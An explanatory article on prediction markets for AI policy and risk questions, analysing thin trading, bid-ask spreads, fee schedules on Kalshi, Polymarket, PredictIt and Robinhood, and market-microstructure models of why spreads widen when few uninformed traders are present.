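# Fees, spreads and subsidies in thin prediction markets on AI policy and risk

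## How prediction markets work and how thin the AI ones are

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on whether a future event will happen. Economists value the prices these markets produce. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a planner can, and in 2007 scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Google, Microsoft and the CIA all tried internal markets, none of them large. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current one and now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, recounts this history in the magazine Asterisk (2026) before asking what the public markets have delivered.

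The two leading public prediction markets are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is an American exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and its main exchange is outside the United States. It claims to block American users. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress*, people dispute how well the block works and whether it was meant to work.

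Trading across all prediction markets reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, according to the investment firm a16z crypto (Basis Desk, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume*, 2026). Sport and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November, while finance and economics together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, 2026). Questions about AI policy, risk and progress share the small remainder with elections, the weather and every other topic, and many of the AI questions barely trade.

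### What a contract pays and what its price means

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Until then, people trade it at prices from 1 to 99 cents. The Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, that a "yes" contract priced at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at 40, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 30% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles only roughly where traders no longer expect a profit, because fees, the wait for the payout and caution stop people from trading on small disagreements.

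A price is a probability for the event as the contract defines it, which may not be the event a reader has in mind. The example from here on is Kalshi's contract "AI regulation by 2027?". Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* requires a bill that the Library of Congress lists as having become law. The bill must forbid the creation of products that use large language models (the software behind chatbots), limit how companies train them, bar certain uses, or restrict their trade across borders. An executive order doesn't count, and neither does a state law or a federal act that only pays for research.

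The 2025 edition of the same question shows how much the wording matters. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Many people would call that a law regulating AI, but the contract kept trading. That December, Robinhood's page for it, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, carried a note about the Act and showed a price of 1 cent. The low price did not mean that Congress had done nothing about AI.

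### The order book

Traders set the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket. Each exchange keeps an order book, which lists the price and quantity of every standing offer to buy or sell a contract. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and one who trades at once by accepting a waiting offer is a taker.

On 21 April 2026, the highest price any buyer offered (the bid) for "AI regulation by 2027?" was 19 cents and the lowest price any seller would accept (the ask) was 26 cents, a wide gap of 7 cents. Nobody had traded in the previous 24 hours. Open interest was about $13,000, and the contract had 255 days to run, until 1 January 2027.

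An offer to sell "yes" at 26 cents is the same as an offer to buy "no" at 74. When a taker accepts it, the "yes" buyer puts up 26 cents and the "no" buyer 74, the exchange holds the dollar, and whoever is right collects it. Buying both sides from the waiting offers that day would have cost 26 cents for "yes" and 81 for "no", or $1.07 for a certain payout of $1. The extra 7 cents is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask.

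The spread is a problem for people who only read the price as well as for people who trade. Readers usually take the midpoint, here 22.5%, but any belief from 19% to 26% is consistent with the same quotes. Someone who has studied Congress closely and arrived at 24% can't profit by accepting either quote, since they would expect to lose 2 cents buying at 26 cents and 5 cents selling at 19. The spread therefore creates a no-trade band, the range of beliefs within which trading loses money after all costs, so nobody corrects the price. Fees and locked-up money widen the band. The trader could instead post a bid at 22 cents and wait for a seller, but on a day without a single trade the wait may be long, and waiting carries its own risk, discussed below.

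Depth is how many contracts a trader can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. By late 2025, according to blocmates' *The State of Prediction Markets*, Kalshi and Polymarket had thousands of markets where a $10,000 trade would move the price by a cent or less. In the AI regulation market, by contrast, $10,000 would buy about 38,000 contracts at 26 cents each, roughly three times as many as existed.

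That last comparison rests on open interest, which is the number of unsettled contracts that people hold, counted at $1 each. Volume is the number of contracts traded. When a new buyer of "yes" meets a new buyer of "no", both figures go up by one. When a holder sells to a newcomer, only volume rises. When two holders on opposite sides both get out by trading with each other, volume rises and open interest falls. Volume can therefore be high while little money is at stake, and most published figures widen the gap by counting every contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a September day with $3.01 billion of volume, 38% came from long-shot parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. The people buying them had staked $4.1 million, or less than half a cent for each dollar of reported parlay volume.

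Units also matter when volumes are very small. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket's tracker page *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed the AI regulation contract at 17%, with $31 traded in 24 hours and about $7,100 since it opened. That total is smaller than April's open interest, which would be impossible if both figures counted contracts, because every open contract is created by a trade. ClearMarket is apparently counting cash paid, and $31 buys about 180 contracts at 17 cents each.

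With no news, a 22.5% chance spread evenly over 255 days falls to about 19% when 212 days remain, because Congress has less time left to pass a bill. Starting from April's bid gives 16%, and starting from April's ask gives 22%. The June price is within that range, so the whole move from April to June is consistent with six weeks in which no new information reached the market.

Kalshi's terms let a single member hold a position of up to $25,000 in this contract, but in April all members' positions combined came to about half that.

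### Why somebody has to lose

A "yes" contract and its matching "no" contract together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so before fees, any money one trader makes is money another trader loses. After fees, traders as a group lose money. Shares are different because a company can earn profits for all its owners at once. An informed trader, whose estimate is better than the market price because of skill, research or private knowledge, can profit only from someone who knows less or doesn't much mind losing.

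Some uninformed traders trade for fun, some overestimate how much they know, and others are hedging. *Prediction markets*, a survey by Gerlacher and Cohen (2026) for the American Institute for Boys and Men, describes a company that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress and buys contracts on the Democrats winning. If the Republicans hold on, the company loses its stake but avoids the taxes, and it may be content with that. Hedgers and gamblers both count as uninformed here because they aren't trading on a better forecast. Sports markets attract many uninformed traders. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova that one group of institutions on these venues makes its money by trading against the biases of small traders, such as their habit of overpaying for long shots.

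Without these people, trading would soon nearly stop. Suppose the only traders in the AI regulation contract are two careful analysts of Congress. One offers to sell at 26 cents. The other thinks the contract is worth 28 and is about to buy, but then wonders why a careful analyst would sell at 26. She takes the offer as evidence that the contract is worth less than she thought, lowers her estimate, and no longer has a reason to buy.

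Makers are in the worst position because their offers stay open while news changes what the contracts are worth. In an example from Gerlacher and Cohen, a trader has offered to sell contracts that pay if the Lakers lose, and then a star player gets injured. Whoever hears first buys at the old price, and the maker takes the loss. Economists call this adverse selection, a maker's loss from trading with people who know more. Makers on an exchange can't limit customers who win too often, as a bookmaker can. In a busy market, they cover these losses with the spread they earn from other traders, but the AI regulation contract has very few other traders. If a maker had taken the other side of all 180 or so contracts traded that June day, and had earned half of April's 7-cent spread on each, it would have made a little over $6. A surprise announcement from a Senate committee could wipe out months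 of that income.

In April 2026 the Senate changed its rules to bar senators, Senate officers and Senate employees from taking part in prediction markets, according to the Congressional Research Service. A staffer who knows that an AI bill is about to move isn't allowed to trade on it. This makes market makers a little less likely to lose money to better-informed traders, but it also means the price leaves out the kind of information that readers of the forecast would most like to have.

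Exchanges need makers, because without standing offers nobody trades and nobody pays a fee. They attract makers with rebates, special payments and faster data. Kalshi also has an in-house trading team, which Gerlacher and Cohen describe as providing liquidity even at a loss. A Kalshi co-founder says that a strict wall keeps the team from getting inside information from the exchange. If no one steps in, the order book shrinks to a single bid and a single ask, or to nothing, and a website may go on showing a price at which nobody has traded for days. Kalshi claims that 70% of its visitors look at the odds without trading, so they pay the makers nothing for a forecast they may value a good deal.

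### Where the AI money goes

The AI questions with real volume are mostly bets on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. In Asterisk, Schwarz counted about $25 million traded on them across Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that traders put $2.7 billion into the 2026 US midterm elections on the same two venues. That is about a hundred times as much, though the two counts may measure volume differently.

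Schwarz thinks that generating new information about emerging technology is one of the better things a prediction market could do, and he can easily imagine organisations wanting it. But he found the existing AI markets "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision", whether a firm picking a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation. One of his examples is Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI. A week is too short to plan around, and the contract settles on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by votes and that, he says, AI experts don't regard as a credible measure.

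It's easy to see why people trade it anyway. Much like sport, it has a weekly result, a public league table and a few famous rivals. A question about Congress passing a certain kind of statute in the next eight months has none of these.

Markets on the price of computing power look more promising, because businesses that rent AI chips have a practical reason to hedge against a jump in rents. In the summer of 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket began listing contracts on questions such as whether an hour on Nvidia's H200, a chip widely used to run AI models, would cost more than $5 that month. Emily Nicolle reported in an August 2026 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, that barely anyone was trading them. Kalshi's busiest compute market that month had recorded slightly more than $100,000 in trades at face value, and Polymarket's about half as much. A Kalshi contract on the average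 price of an OpenAI token, the unit in which AI companies bill their customers, had almost no volume. The prices were inaccurate too. The analytics firm Allium calculated that two days before close, Kalshi's estimate for a benchmark Nvidia chip missed by a median of 10%.

Nicolle suggests that it may simply be early, but her hunch is that the small traders who make up most of the clientele care more about elections and crypto than about chip rental. That would explain the lack of gamblers but not the lack of hedgers, which a story in Chernikova may help explain. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston energy broker, pitched event contracts to its longtime power and gas clients, expecting them to try something small on weekly gas storage figures, but none did. Its first customer was a hedge fund run by a friend of one of the firm's directors. Greenlight's later trades on Kalshi have typically been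 between $100,000 and $250,000, so an ordinary one is at least about as large as the busiest compute market's entire volume that August.

AI regulation has never drawn much money on prediction markets, though trading has been busier at times. The tracking site Quiver Quantitative recorded 93,613 contracts traded in the 2025 edition since it opened in May 2024, with 26,629 still open. At that point, the site called it one of the hottest markets on Kalshi because 9,330 contracts had traded in a day. The price was 6 cents, so if those were all purchases of "yes", the buyers had paid about $560 in total.

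Markets on other important subjects have also been thin. When Kalshi launched in 2021, it listed weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of regular, checkable series that experts had asked for. Schwarz puts their average volume at $8,000 a market, which he considers too low to be credible. A week before the Omicron wave arrived, one of them gave German cases a 3% chance of passing 35,000, and they did. Policy markets have a higher total volume, at $1.42 billion across 1,710 markets, but nearly half of that was on three topics: a government shutdown, the nomination of a Federal Reserve chair and the TikTok ban.

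The boom in sport has not so far lifted volume in other markets. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $4.7 billion in November 2024 to $26 billion in May 2026, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Monthly volume in the markets that Schwarz classes as potentially useful peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million by early 2026.

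## What trading fees take from a correct forecast

Fees widen the no-trade band, which for the AI regulation contract already ran from 19% to 26% in April 2026. The amount depends on the venue. A trader who buys at 50 cents needs a forecast of 50.25% to break even in one part of Polymarket, and as much as 55.4% on PredictIt, an American exchange for political questions.

In the formulas below, p is the price of a contract as a fraction of a dollar, and q is the buyer's own probability that it will pay out. With fees, the buyer can expect a profit only if q is above the break-even belief, which is higher than p. The formulas also cover someone who thinks the price is too high, since that person can buy "no".

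### Fees on winnings

PredictIt charges 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals, according to a review from around the start of 2026 by InGame, a gambling-industry news site. Prediction Hunt, a price-comparison site, gives the same figures for 2026 and says the 10% applies to gross profit, so a loss on one contract doesn't reduce the fee on another.

Call the share of profit that the venue takes f. A buyer who wins keeps (1 − p)(1 − f), and a buyer who loses is out p. The trade breaks even when q(1 − p)(1 − f) equals (1 − q)p, so the buyer needs

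q > p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If a contract costs 50 cents and the market charges a 10% fee on profits, the buyer earns 45 cents on a win and loses 50 cents on a loss. The buyer has to be right 52.6% of the time to break even.

The withdrawal fee is harsher because it applies to the stake as well as the profit. If the buyer deposits money for this one trade and then withdraws everything, a winning 50-cent contract leaves 95 cents before withdrawal and 90.25 cents after it, so the break-even belief rises to 50/90.25, or 55.4%. At a price of 90 cents, a win returns 94.05 cents, so the break-even belief is 95.7%. At 95 cents, even a buyer who is certain to win loses money, because the contract returns about 94.5 cents after both fees.

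For regular customers, the hurdle goes back to 52.6%, because money already in their accounts will lose 5% on withdrawal whether or not they make this trade. The full 55.4% applies to someone who opens an account for a single question, as a specialist in AI law probably would. InGame also reports that PredictIt holds new funds for 30 days and limits each position to $3,500. If that specialist put the whole $3,500 into contracts at 50 cents and the true chance was 60%, the expected profit would be $700 without fees and about $290 with them.

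Few other venues charge this way. The Substack author whirligigbear, in *A quick survey of prediction market fees*, found that Crypto.com added a charge on winning trades of 10 cents for a $10 contract and $1.99 for a $100 one, on top of its fixed fees. Anyone who buys the $100 contract at $99 therefore loses money even when they are right, because the charge is larger than the $1 gain. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees* lists a 2% fee on net profits for Polymarket's global site, but Polymarket's own documentation lists neither that fee nor one on withdrawals.

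### Fees that scale with the price

Kalshi and Polymarket charge the taker at the moment of the trade. For C contracts at price p, the fee is r × C × p × (1 − p), where r is a rate that the venue sets. A buyer therefore pays p plus r·p(1 − p) for something worth q, and needs

q > p + r·p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at 50 cents, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 10 or 90 cents and to about 0.01 at 1 or 99 cents.

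Kalshi's *Fees* describes the charge as a fee on "expected earnings", which explains the formula. Someone who buys at a fair price of p wins 1 − p with probability p, so they expect to win p(1 − p) on average. Kalshi takes its percentage of that amount in advance, whether or not the buyer wins. On average, PredictIt's 10% fee on actual profits costs a buyer slightly more than a price-scaled fee with r = 0.10 would. Makers on PredictIt also pay its fee, while most makers on Kalshi pay nothing.

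Kalshi's general fee rate is 0.07. That rate appears in a schedule it filed with the CFTC, apparently in 2022, and Allium's *Kalshi Fees* gave the same figure in September 2026. On a 50-cent contract, the fee is 1.75 cents, which raises the break-even belief to 51.75%. The specialist with $3,500 and a 60% belief would expect to keep about $578 of the $700.

Kalshi doesn't charge the same rate on every contract. It can attach a multiplier to any series of contracts, and Allium's *Series Fee Changes* logs those adjustments. Oddpool, a site that covers prediction markets, counts roughly a hundred series that depart from the default rate, including a few that are free. The exceptions listed by the sports site Saturday Down South are mostly in sport, crypto and economic data, but they include a contract with no fees called "Will the Citrini Scenario Materialize?" The name apparently refers to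 an AI-driven economic crisis that the firm Citrini Research imagined in early 2026. If so, Kalshi lets people trade at least one AI risk question without fees. Kalshi presumably charges the standard rate on the AI regulation contract, which Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists under Politics.

Some Kalshi markets also charge makers, usually at 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate. In August 2026, Kalshi began charging makers on parlays at half the taker rate (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

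Polymarket's rates have changed much more. According to its changelog, it first charged taker fees on 5 January 2026, on 15-minute crypto markets. On 30 March it extended them to Politics, Tech and most other categories. Until then, its AI questions had been free to trade. The rate for both Politics and Tech was 0.04, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, or 1 cent a contract at a price of 50 cents. Analysts often quote this as 1%, as pineanalytics did in *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, but that is a share of the dollar the contract might pay, and the fee is 2% of the 50 cents the buyer puts up.

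Polymarket changed its rates again at the end of 20 November 2026. The rate is now 0.05 for Tech, elections and questions that fit no other category, 0.01 for politics other than elections, and zero for Geopolitics. The change raised the fee on a technology question by a quarter and cut the fee on a question about legislation by three quarters.

Polymarket refunds heavy traders 10% to 60% of their taker fees, depending on which of five tiers they reach. It added the top tier in November. An expert who trades one AI question a year won't reach any tier and pays the full rate.

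### Which rate an AI question pays

Polymarket has no "AI policy" category, and the fee depends on the category the exchange assigns to the question. BetaPoly, a practice site that draws on Polymarket's data, lists the exchange's market "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" under "Politics·AI" and showed a price of 27%. ClearMarket files the same question under technology, with "politics" among the tags, but that label is ClearMarket's own and doesn't affect the fee.

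A taker who buys 1,000 contracts at 27 cents pays $1.97 in fees if Polymarket classifies the question as Politics and $9.86 if it classifies it as Tech. The break-even probability is 27.2% at the Politics rate and 28.0% at the Tech rate. BetaPoly's label suggests that the Politics rate applies, but this is secondhand evidence.

Fees may also depend on when a market opened. As of May 2026, 0xinsider, a site about trading on these venues, reported that Polymarket charged fees only on markets created on or after the day the fees took effect. Under that rule, traders would have paid no fees on a long-running AI question from 2025 but would have paid them on a new question about the same subject. The fee parameters that Polymarket publishes for each market are a dependable way to check.

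Other AI questions are harder to categorize. A bet on which company has the top-ranked model seems to belong in Tech, where the fee rate is 0.05. A question about an arms-control treaty for AI could count as Geopolitics and have no fee, and one about an AI disaster could fall into the catch-all category at 0.05. These are guesses from the category names. They suggest that AI policy questions now tend to be cheaper to trade on Polymarket than AI progress questions, and much cheaper than on Kalshi, where the standard rate is seven times Polymarket's rate for non-election politics.

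### Flat fees and small orders

Brokers who pass customers' orders to an exchange often charge a flat amount per contract. Robinhood charges 2 cents, according to InGame (2026). Sleeper's *Fee Disclosure* (2025) split a similar charge into 1 cent for Sleeper and 1 cent for Kalshi. With a 2-cent fee, the buyer expects a profit only if the probability q exceeds the price p by more than 0.02. The fee is 4% of a 50-cent stake and 200% of a 1-cent stake.

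Fees are the biggest problem for contracts that are nearly certain to pay. Whirligigbear noted that Robinhood won't execute trades at 98 or 99 cents. With the fee, a contract at 98 cents costs a full dollar, and one at 99 cents costs more than it can pay. In December 2025, Robinhood's page showed last year's AI regulation contract at 1 cent. A customer who was sure that no such law would pass would have had to buy "no" at around 99 cents, and couldn't have done so on Robinhood.

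Kalshi's flat fees took a large share of the stake on long shots. Its *Market Specific Fees* page lists a flat cent per contract for the 2025 Super Bowl, charged to both makers and takers. In other markets where Kalshi charged makers, the fee was a flat quarter of a cent per contract until July 2025. InGame calculated that someone trading only 1% outcomes paid a quarter of their stake in fees, and the professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained about the effect on golf markets, where nearly every player is a long shot. Kalshi then replaced the flat charge with one that depends on the contract's price.

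Rounding makes a price-scaled fee more like a flat fee on very small orders. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange rounds the fee up to the next hundredth of a cent, then takes whatever extra brings an ordinary customer's balance to a whole cent. The fee on one contract at 10 cents should be 0.63 cents, but the customer pays 1 cent, for a total of 11 cents. A hundred contracts at that price carry a fee of 63 cents, so the fee per contract is more than a third lower. *Kalshi Fees* (Pacheco, 2026) compares the two order sizes at several prices.

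Kalshi refunds a cent whenever the rounding on a single order adds up to more than a cent, so an order that fills in pieces costs little more than one that fills at once. The refund doesn't combine rounding across separate orders. At 10 cents a contract, the fees are 10 cents for ten one-contract orders and 7 cents for one ten-contract order. In a thin market, a trader who buys a few contracts whenever an offer appears may well be placing separate orders. Rounding has little effect on firms that are direct members of the exchange, since Kalshi rounds their balances to a hundredth of a cent. Polymarket rounds to a thousandth of a cent for all traders.

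The table gives the belief a buyer needs to break even on fees alone, at three prices.

| Fee | Buying at 10 cents | Buying at 50 cents | Buying at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Polymarket, Geopolitics) | 10.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Rate 0.01 (Polymarket, politics except elections) | 10.1% | 50.25% | 90.1% |
| Rate 0.05 (Polymarket, Tech) | 10.45% | 51.25% | 90.45% |
| Rate 0.07 (Kalshi, standard) | 10.6% | 51.75% | 90.6% |
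| Rate 0.07, one contract only | 11.0% | 52.0% | 91.0% |
| Flat 2 cents (Robinhood) | 12.0% | 52.0% | 92.0% |
| 10% of profit (PredictIt, money stays in) | 11.0% | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| 10% of profit and 5% of withdrawal (PredictIt, one trade) | 11.6% | 55.4% | 95.7% |

At April's quotes for the AI regulation contract, Kalshi's standard fee widens the no-trade band from 7 points to 9.4, raising the upper limit from 26% to 27.3% and reducing the lower one from 19% to 17.9%. For someone buying or selling a single contract, the band runs from 17% to 28%. The spread is still the larger cost here, and a trader can avoid the fee by posting an order and waiting, though the order may not be filled.

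### Where fees leave prices wrong

A band of a few points matters little around 50%, because a reader would hardly act differently on 50% and 52%. Near zero, where forecasts for many AI risk questions belong, the same band can be most of the forecast.

If a contract on an AI disaster trades at 3 cents, an expert who is confident that the chance is 1% would buy "no" at 97 cents, expecting it to be worth 99. On Kalshi's standard terms, the fee is a fifth of a cent and the trade still earns about 1.8 cents. With a flat 2-cent fee, it earns nothing. On PredictIt's terms, a newcomer would get back less than 95 cents for a winning contract that cost 97. Under the last two fee schedules, the price can therefore stay at 3 cents, three times as high as it should be, however many experts agree that the chance is 1%.

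Likely outcomes have the opposite problem, mostly because of the withdrawal fee. Suppose every careful trader believes that an event has a 90% chance. With only the 10% fee on profits, they will buy "yes" at up to 89.0 cents and buy "no" once "yes" reaches 90.9, so the price can rest anywhere in between. That range extends less than a tenth of a cent further below 90 cents than above it. With the 5% withdrawal fee added, they won't buy "yes" above 84.1 cents, but they will still buy "no" when "yes" passes 91.4. The price can now sit almost 6 cents too low but only 1.4 cents too high.

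The withdrawal fee applies to a payout of nearly a dollar, and a contract with a 90% chance pays out nine times as often as one with a 10% chance. The buyer of the likely outcome therefore expects to lose about 4.5 cents to the fee, and the buyer of the unlikely one about half a cent.

Fees also keep the prices of competing outcomes from adding up to $1. Suppose exactly one of five AI companies will have the top-ranked model on some date, and their "yes" prices are 40, 30, 20, 12 and 6 cents, a total of $1.08. A trader could buy "no" on all five for $3.92. Four of those contracts will pay $1 each, so the trader is certain to make 8 cents before fees. Without fees, such trades would push the "yes" prices down until they totaled close to $1.

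Under a 10% fee on gross profit, the trader's profit is no longer certain. If the favourite wins, the four winning "no" contracts make 68 cents, the fee is 6.8 cents, and the trader keeps 1.2 cents. If the 6-cent outsider wins, the contracts make $1.02, the fee is 10.2 cents, and the trader loses 2.2 cents. The 5% withdrawal fee on nearly $4 would cost about 20 cents more. Since correcting the total no longer guarantees a profit, it can stay at $1.08. With many unlikely outcomes, it could rise to about $1.11 before a trader paying only the 10% fee could be sure of a profit.

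The price-scaled fee does less harm, but it still reduces the profit. At Kalshi's standard rate, buying the five "no" contracts costs 5.4 cents in fees and leaves 2.6 cents of certain profit. At Polymarket's Tech rate, the fees are 3.9 cents and the profit is 4.1 cents. With many unlikely outcomes, the "yes" prices could still add up to about $1.08 at Kalshi's rate before this trade became profitable.

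When the prices of a market's possible outcomes add up to more than 100%, a reader can divide each price by the total, but this assumes they are all too high by the same proportion. If the long shots are the overpriced ones, which seems likely because small traders tend to overpay for them, dividing leaves their prices too high and makes the favourite's too low.

The scaled fee takes a much larger share of the gain from a trader who sells early than from one who holds the contract to the end. Someone who buys at 50 cents on Kalshi and sells at 60, with both orders filled immediately, pays fees of 1.75 cents and then 1.68, about a third of the 10-cent gain. PredictIt would take 1 cent from the same gain if the money stayed in the account. This matters for AI questions that run for years, because a trader may well be right early and want the money back before the question resolves.

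### What the fees pay for

Exchanges have a reasonable argument for charging fees. Kalshi makes its money from them, and writing contract rules, settling disputes and dealing with regulators all cost money. But a thin AI market brings in almost nothing toward these costs. On the June day when about 180 AI regulation contracts traded at 17 cents, the standard fee on all of them would have come to $1.78. Fees from busier markets were covering this one's costs, and Kalshi could have waived its fee here and lost almost nothing.

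Polymarket justifies the fees by saying they fund payments to makers, who then post larger orders at narrower spreads. Its *Maker Rebates Program* now returns up to 15% of the taker fee, but only to makers with at least $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days. A maker can reach that volume in other markets and earn the rebate on an AI question, but one who quotes only AI questions would probably never qualify.

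When Polymarket introduced its first fees, HODL FM quoted a trader who argued that they add friction to fake trading, in which people trade with themselves to make an account or a market look busy. The arithmetic supports this in the middle of the price range. Trading a million contracts with oneself at 50 cents costs $12,500 at the Tech rate, before any rebate. At 1 cent, the same trade costs $495 and usually adds just as much to published volume. In Geopolitics, it costs nothing. Because the fee shrinks as prices approach 0 or 100 cents, it deters fake trading least at the prices where honest traders also pay the least.

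Another argument for fees is that they deter traders who profit from speed. In short crypto markets, some traders were profiting from seeing a price move elsewhere before makers on Polymarket could update their orders. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* put the new fee at up to about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract, more than those traders typically made. Oddpool adds that a fee that peaks at 50 cents compensates makers for the greater risk they take there. But it does so only to the extent that the exchange passes the money on to them, and most Kalshi markets simply exempt makers from the fee.

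AI policy markets seldom have a faster price for traders to copy, so taker fees lose most of their value as protection for makers. They still give makers some protection against small pieces of news. If a maker offers "yes" at 26 cents on Kalshi, the 1.3-cent fee means nobody gains by buying until the contract is worth more than 27.3 cents. The same fee also discourages well-informed traders from correcting the price. In a market where nearly everyone who trades is informed, the exchange can't charge traders who react to small news without also charging those who correct the price.

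## Why spreads widen when few uninformed traders are present

Makers set the spread, which in April cost a trader in the AI regulation contract more than Kalshi's fee did. Part of the spread covers makers' time and the money they tie up. But Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that adverse selection would make a spread necessary even if makers had no such costs.

### The Glosten-Milgrom model

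Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1. Of every 100 orders, 10 come from traders who already know the outcome and 90 come from uninformed traders who buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart.

If the event is going to happen, all 10 informed traders and about 45 of the others buy, which makes 55 buy orders. If it isn't, the informed traders sell, leaving 45 buy orders. So when a buy order arrives, the chance that the event will happen is 55%, and a maker who sold at 50 cents would lose an average of 5 cents. The maker breaks even by asking 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, bidding 45. At an ask of 55, the maker loses 45 cents on each of 55 contracts if the event happens and gains 55 cents on each of 45 if it doesn't, so the possible loss and gain are both $24.75.

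Write m for the informed share of orders. The chance of a buy order is m + (1 − m)/2 if the event will happen and (1 − m)/2 if it won't, the same two quantities that *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) derives for this setting. With an even prior, the break-even quotes are

ask = (1 + m)/2, bid = (1 − m)/2, spread = m

Now suppose half of the uninformed traders leave, while the number of informed traders and what they know stay the same. Informed orders are now 10 out of 55, so m rises from 10% to about 18%. The maker has to ask 59 cents and bid 41, which widens the spread from 10 cents to 18.

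When the starting probability p isn't 50%, the ask becomes

ask = p(1 + m) / (p(1 + m) + (1 − p)(1 − m))

and the bid is the same expression with the signs in front of m reversed. For the AI regulation contract, whose midpoint in April was 22.5%, an informed share of 10% gives a bid of 19.2 cents and an ask of 26.2. The real quotes were 19 and 26. That is partly luck, since real makers also want paying for their trouble, and nobody knows for certain what Congress will do. If half of the uninformed traders then left, the quotes would move to about 17 and 30.

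Most informed traders forecast only somewhat better than the market. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) treats the adverse-selection part of the spread as the informed share of orders multiplied by an informed trader's expected gain per trade. In the even-chance example, if informed traders pick the right side 60% of the time instead of always, the ask is 50 cents plus 10 cents times m, the informed share. At m = 10%, the spread is only 2 cents.

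### When everyone who trades is informed

If the 60% traders stay and all the uninformed ones leave, m is 100% and the ask is 60 cents. An expert who estimates 60% from research can buy at that price but expects to gain nothing, so any fee gives the trade an expected loss.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982, now known as the no-trade theorem. If traders would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, have no reason to trade except information, and all know this about one another, then private information can't lead to a trade that both sides expect to profit from. Each side would take the other's offer as a sign that something is wrong with the trade. The two careful analysts of Congress who decide not to trade at 26 cents are an example.

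The no-trade theorem doesn't apply to sports markets because gamblers trade in them, but AI policy questions attract few gamblers or hedgers. If the only people interested are specialists who respect each other's judgment, the theorem implies that the order book will be empty.

The theorem doesn't apply when traders interpret the same evidence differently, an exception that may matter more for AI than for most subjects. People who worry about AI catastrophe and people who think the worry is absurd can look at the same facts, know each other's views, and still each believe the other is mistaken, so both are willing to trade. This would predict more trading on AI risk than on the details of a bill, at least while both camps are willing to put up money.

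Even then, somebody has to post the first offer. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that a trader in a thin market has a reason not to, since the order shows everyone what the trader thinks and probably won't find a counterparty. Their remedy is a market maker who is willing to lose money on average. The other traders can then all expect to gain, so the theorem no longer applies.

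### Whether fees drive out the informed

The spread model suggests a way to test the common claim that trading fees keep experts out of prediction markets. If a fee mainly drove out informed traders, makers would lose less to them and could narrow their quotes, whereas quotes would widen if the fee mainly drove out uninformed traders.

In early 2026 Polymarket introduced taker fees for crypto, then for some sports, then for most other categories, which created something close to an experiment. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects about 1.2 billion records of trades on Polymarket's first exchange contracts, from November 2022 until they closed on 28 April 2026. It compares how markets changed once their category's fee began with how other markets changed in the same months.

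Qin and Yang estimate that the effective spread (the spread traders actually faced, calculated from trade prices) rose by 0.8 cents in the main group of markets after the fees began. Their formula measures half the distance between bid and ask, so the full gap may have grown by about 1.6 cents. Order flow also became more one-sided, by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, with larger rises in sports and in short-term price bets. The share of fake trading among linked accounts fell by about 0.04 percentage points. Qin and Yang's explanation is that casual traders care more about a fee than people who expect a large profit, so casual traders left first and market makers widened their quotes against those who remained.

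This fits the model and is the opposite of the popular claim, but Qin and Yang acknowledge that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of their results are more than 100 standard errors from zero, which they call "implausibly large" and attribute to underestimated standard errors. They ask readers to treat the figures as showing a direction and a rough size. Order flow was also changing before the fees began, and towards the end of the period traders were moving to Polymarket's new exchange contracts.

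That last problem is serious for AI questions, because fees reached Politics and Tech last, on 30 March. If the monthly data count March as a fee month, 29 of its 31 days had no fee. The April data are also hard to interpret. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, notes that Polymarket announced the move on 17 April and told traders to expect to lose all their open orders on the 28th. Market makers who knew this had reasons unrelated to fees to quote less carefully.

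A worse problem may be that the method compares the same market before and after a fee's start date. According to 0xinsider, only markets created on or after that date paid the fee, and Dubach found the same rule in the announcement of one of the crypto changes. If the rule applied to every fee change, the markets that Qin and Yang could observe both before and after the date never paid the fee. Spreads in those markets may still have widened, perhaps because casual traders left the whole site, but the 0.8 cents would then not measure the effect of paying a fee.

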